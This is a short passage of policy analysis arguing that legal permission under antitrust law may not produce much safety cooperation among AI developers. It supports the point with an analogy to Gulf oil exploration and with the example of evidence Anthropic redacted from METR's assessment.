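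In *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, Schnabel and Crane (2026) support a bill that would keep antitrust law from deterring joint work on security risks. Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) argue in *Any State Can Make AI Safety Cooperation Legal* that Congress may not need to act, because any state could authorise companies to coordinate on safety.

Legal permission may not lead to much cooperation, though. Most oil companies in the Gulf were free to explore together, but those that were drilling seldom formed joint ventures with each other. Hendricks and Porter suggest that companies did not want to reveal how they interpreted seismic data, because that skill helped them in the next auction. Each company also had a reason to let its partner pay for the surveys. AI developers have similar secrets. A waiver could make it safe for Anthropic to show OpenAI the evidence it redacted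 from METR's assessment, but Anthropic might still choose not to.
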